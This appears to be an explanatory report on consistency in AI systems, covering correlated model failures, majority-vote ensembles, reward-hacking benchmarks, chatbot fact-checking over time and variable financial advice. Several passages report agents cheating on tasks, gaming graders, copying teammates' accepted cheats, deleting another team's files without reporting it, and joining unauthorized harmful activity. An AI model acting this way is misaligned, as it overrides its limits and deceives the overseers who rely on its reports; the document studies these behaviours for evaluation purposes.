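A second model can correct errors that the first always makes, but only if the two fail on different items. If two models are each right 90% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of items when their failures are independent and on 10% when they fail on the same items. If a company has only two models and they disagree, it knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for jokes or titles. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with similar structure compress better as a pair. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they repeated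 the measurement on scrambled copies of the answers and kept only the part of the difference that the copies did not predict.

Across ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers differed more in structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer. The correlation was weak, averaging −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, but it was negative on all ten.

The researchers then compared groups of five models that decided by majority vote. Of the 501,942 possible groups, they took the 200 with the most varied answers and matched them with other groups of equally accurate models.

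| Per 100 questions | Varied groups | Matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Careful selection removed about one wrong answer in ten. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions and were right about as often when they answered. Tieman and Markou suspect that the gains are small because the models, from 20 providers, are so alike. This fits the finding from Humanity's First Exam that different models tend to fail on the same prompt. All ten benchmarks used questions with fixed answers, so the size of the benefit for agents is unknown.

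Copies of one model are an even weaker safeguard, especially if they can communicate. Tieman and Markou mention the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents joined in unauthorized, harmful activity and few refused. A company that had counted each agent as an independent check on the others would have badly overestimated its protection.

### Consistency of safe conduct

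Consistency also matters for how a model behaves. An agent that leaves other people's files alone in one workplace should do the same in another. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (known as reward hacking). Each model's score is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Among recent models, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

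In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. Faisal reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

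An average cheating rate of 4% could describe a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. With five runs of each of the 25 scenarios, a tester would expect to see the first model cheat at least once in about five scenarios, and the second in only one. The second model is safer for a company that can avoid the bad scenario, but much worse for a company whose work consists entirely of that scenario.

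The averages do limit how concentrated the cheating can be. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, because always cheating in 15 would give an average of only 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating runs add up to a fifth of one scenario's runs, so even if they were all in the same scenario, Astra behaved properly in 80% of runs there. For models with rates of around 4% to 8%, only the results for each scenario can show how concentrated the cheating was.

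A model's behavior can also depend heavily on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with a total of 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work and knew that the system would accept anything that passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 33% cheated. After seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

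The effect carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of agents had such a neighbor, the average would be about 6%, which describes neither group well. A test of isolated agents would miss most of this misconduct. The results are also a reason to keep agents from seeing one another's work if their votes are supposed to be independent.

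Developers try to make conduct consistent through training, with mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Claude should follow. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

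Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Both give a company that deploys a model reason to test its behavior in situations unlike those in its training, and to distrust a good score on a single familiar test.

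### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried to measure how consistently chatbots answer the public. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when they asked the question in different ways.

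They found only a handful of clear consistency failures, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other faults were more widespread. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that failed every day to mention where a rule applies would score well on consistency while misleading users in the rest of the country.

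Full Fact's criteria can also conflict, because an answer should change when the facts do. In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims just before publishing its own fact checks and again afterward. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Every model that first took a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window to be real later gave the correct answer. A measure that rewards repeated answers would count those corrections as inconsistency.

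Grok's first answer included an invented remark attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. A later answer corrected this but introduced a new error, that Mamdani was not the mayor. Nobody can be sure that the fact check caused the change, because there was only one answer from before its publication and one from after, and a second run on the same day might also have differed.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google also said that the models were out of date and that its consumer website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. The objection about interfaces is reasonable, because the performance of the whole product matters to the public. But it applies equally to favorable results that companies obtain through the same interfaces.

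### Steady advice on unsteady answers

A model can be very consistent and still be part of a system that gives erratic results. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models what share of a client's savings should be in stocks. They used 800 real households from a US survey that asked them in 2007 and again in 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. They wrote two prompts for each household, identical except for the answer to that question.

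When the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, the recommended share moved by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Switching between a person's two answers moved it by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Three rewordings of the prompt made little difference. The swings were largest for clients under 40, averaging 20 points, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over.

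These models would score highly on an ordinary consistency test. That score would be partly justified, because the two prompts are not equivalent and a client who wants more risk should get different advice. But people answer the risk question unreliably. In the survey, 41% of households chose a different answer after two years, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.47.

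Classical test theory gives a way to discount such an answer. The adviser should start from what the client's age, income and other facts predict, then move only part of the way toward the stated answer. If ρ is the reliability of the answer and R² is the share of its variance that those facts predict, the part is

(ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the answer changes by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should therefore change by a third of a level. The models discounted the answer much less than this, responding to it 77% to 100% as strongly as they did when the prompt described it as very reliable. By this standard, their advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

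The standard assumes that a model's response to a "very reliable" answer shows how, in the model's judgment, advice should depend on attitude. It also treats every changed answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and some people must really have changed their minds. In a study with a six-month gap and no crisis, the correlation was still only 0.57. Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not what happened to anyone's savings, so they make no claim about harm.

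Two attempted remedies show why steadier advice isn't always better. One was to warn the models that the answer was unreliable. This made their advice vary less, but it also moved the recommendations for cautious clients toward the middle. For clients who had refused to take any risk, the models recommended 22% stocks instead of 4%.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the adviser asked one question when the new answer differed from the old one. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. Real clients will reply less clearly than scripted ones, but the result suggests that improving a model's input can sometimes help a company more than making the model steadier.

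### Objections to consistency as a requirement

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a consistent model can be consistently harmful. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households with the lowest possible willingness to take risks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth. If that is bad advice for a 25-year-old saving for retirement, every such client who asks would get it. A thousand human advisers would probably make more varied mistakes, and some clients would escape them. Repeated errors are easier to find and correct, but only if someone looks for them. A company should therefore set a limit on harm as well as requiring consistency.

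Consistency scores are also easy to game. A model that refuses every request has perfectly consistent results. Cheating can also raise pass^k, because a trick that fools the scoring software every time gives a score of 100%. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found some agents in its own evaluations that had gamed the grader and others that had access to solutions they should not have seen.

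Testers can defend themselves by reading records of what agents did and by keeping their questions secret, as Gray Swan does, but neither defense is complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an AI monitor search its records for actions that break a task's rules or exceed the task's scope. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

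In open-ended work, people often want variety. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same steps each time may be undesirable in creative tasks, and they allow testers to skip measuring it. Models may already offer too little variety. In the answers Tieman and Markou collected, even different companies' models tended to express similar meanings. Pushing each model to repeat itself would reduce variety further.

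The conflict is smaller when a tester separates what should vary from what should not. Someone who asks for ten slogans of at most 50 characters wants ten different slogans, all within the limit. A tester can apply pass^k to the length limit and still count repeated ideas as a fault.
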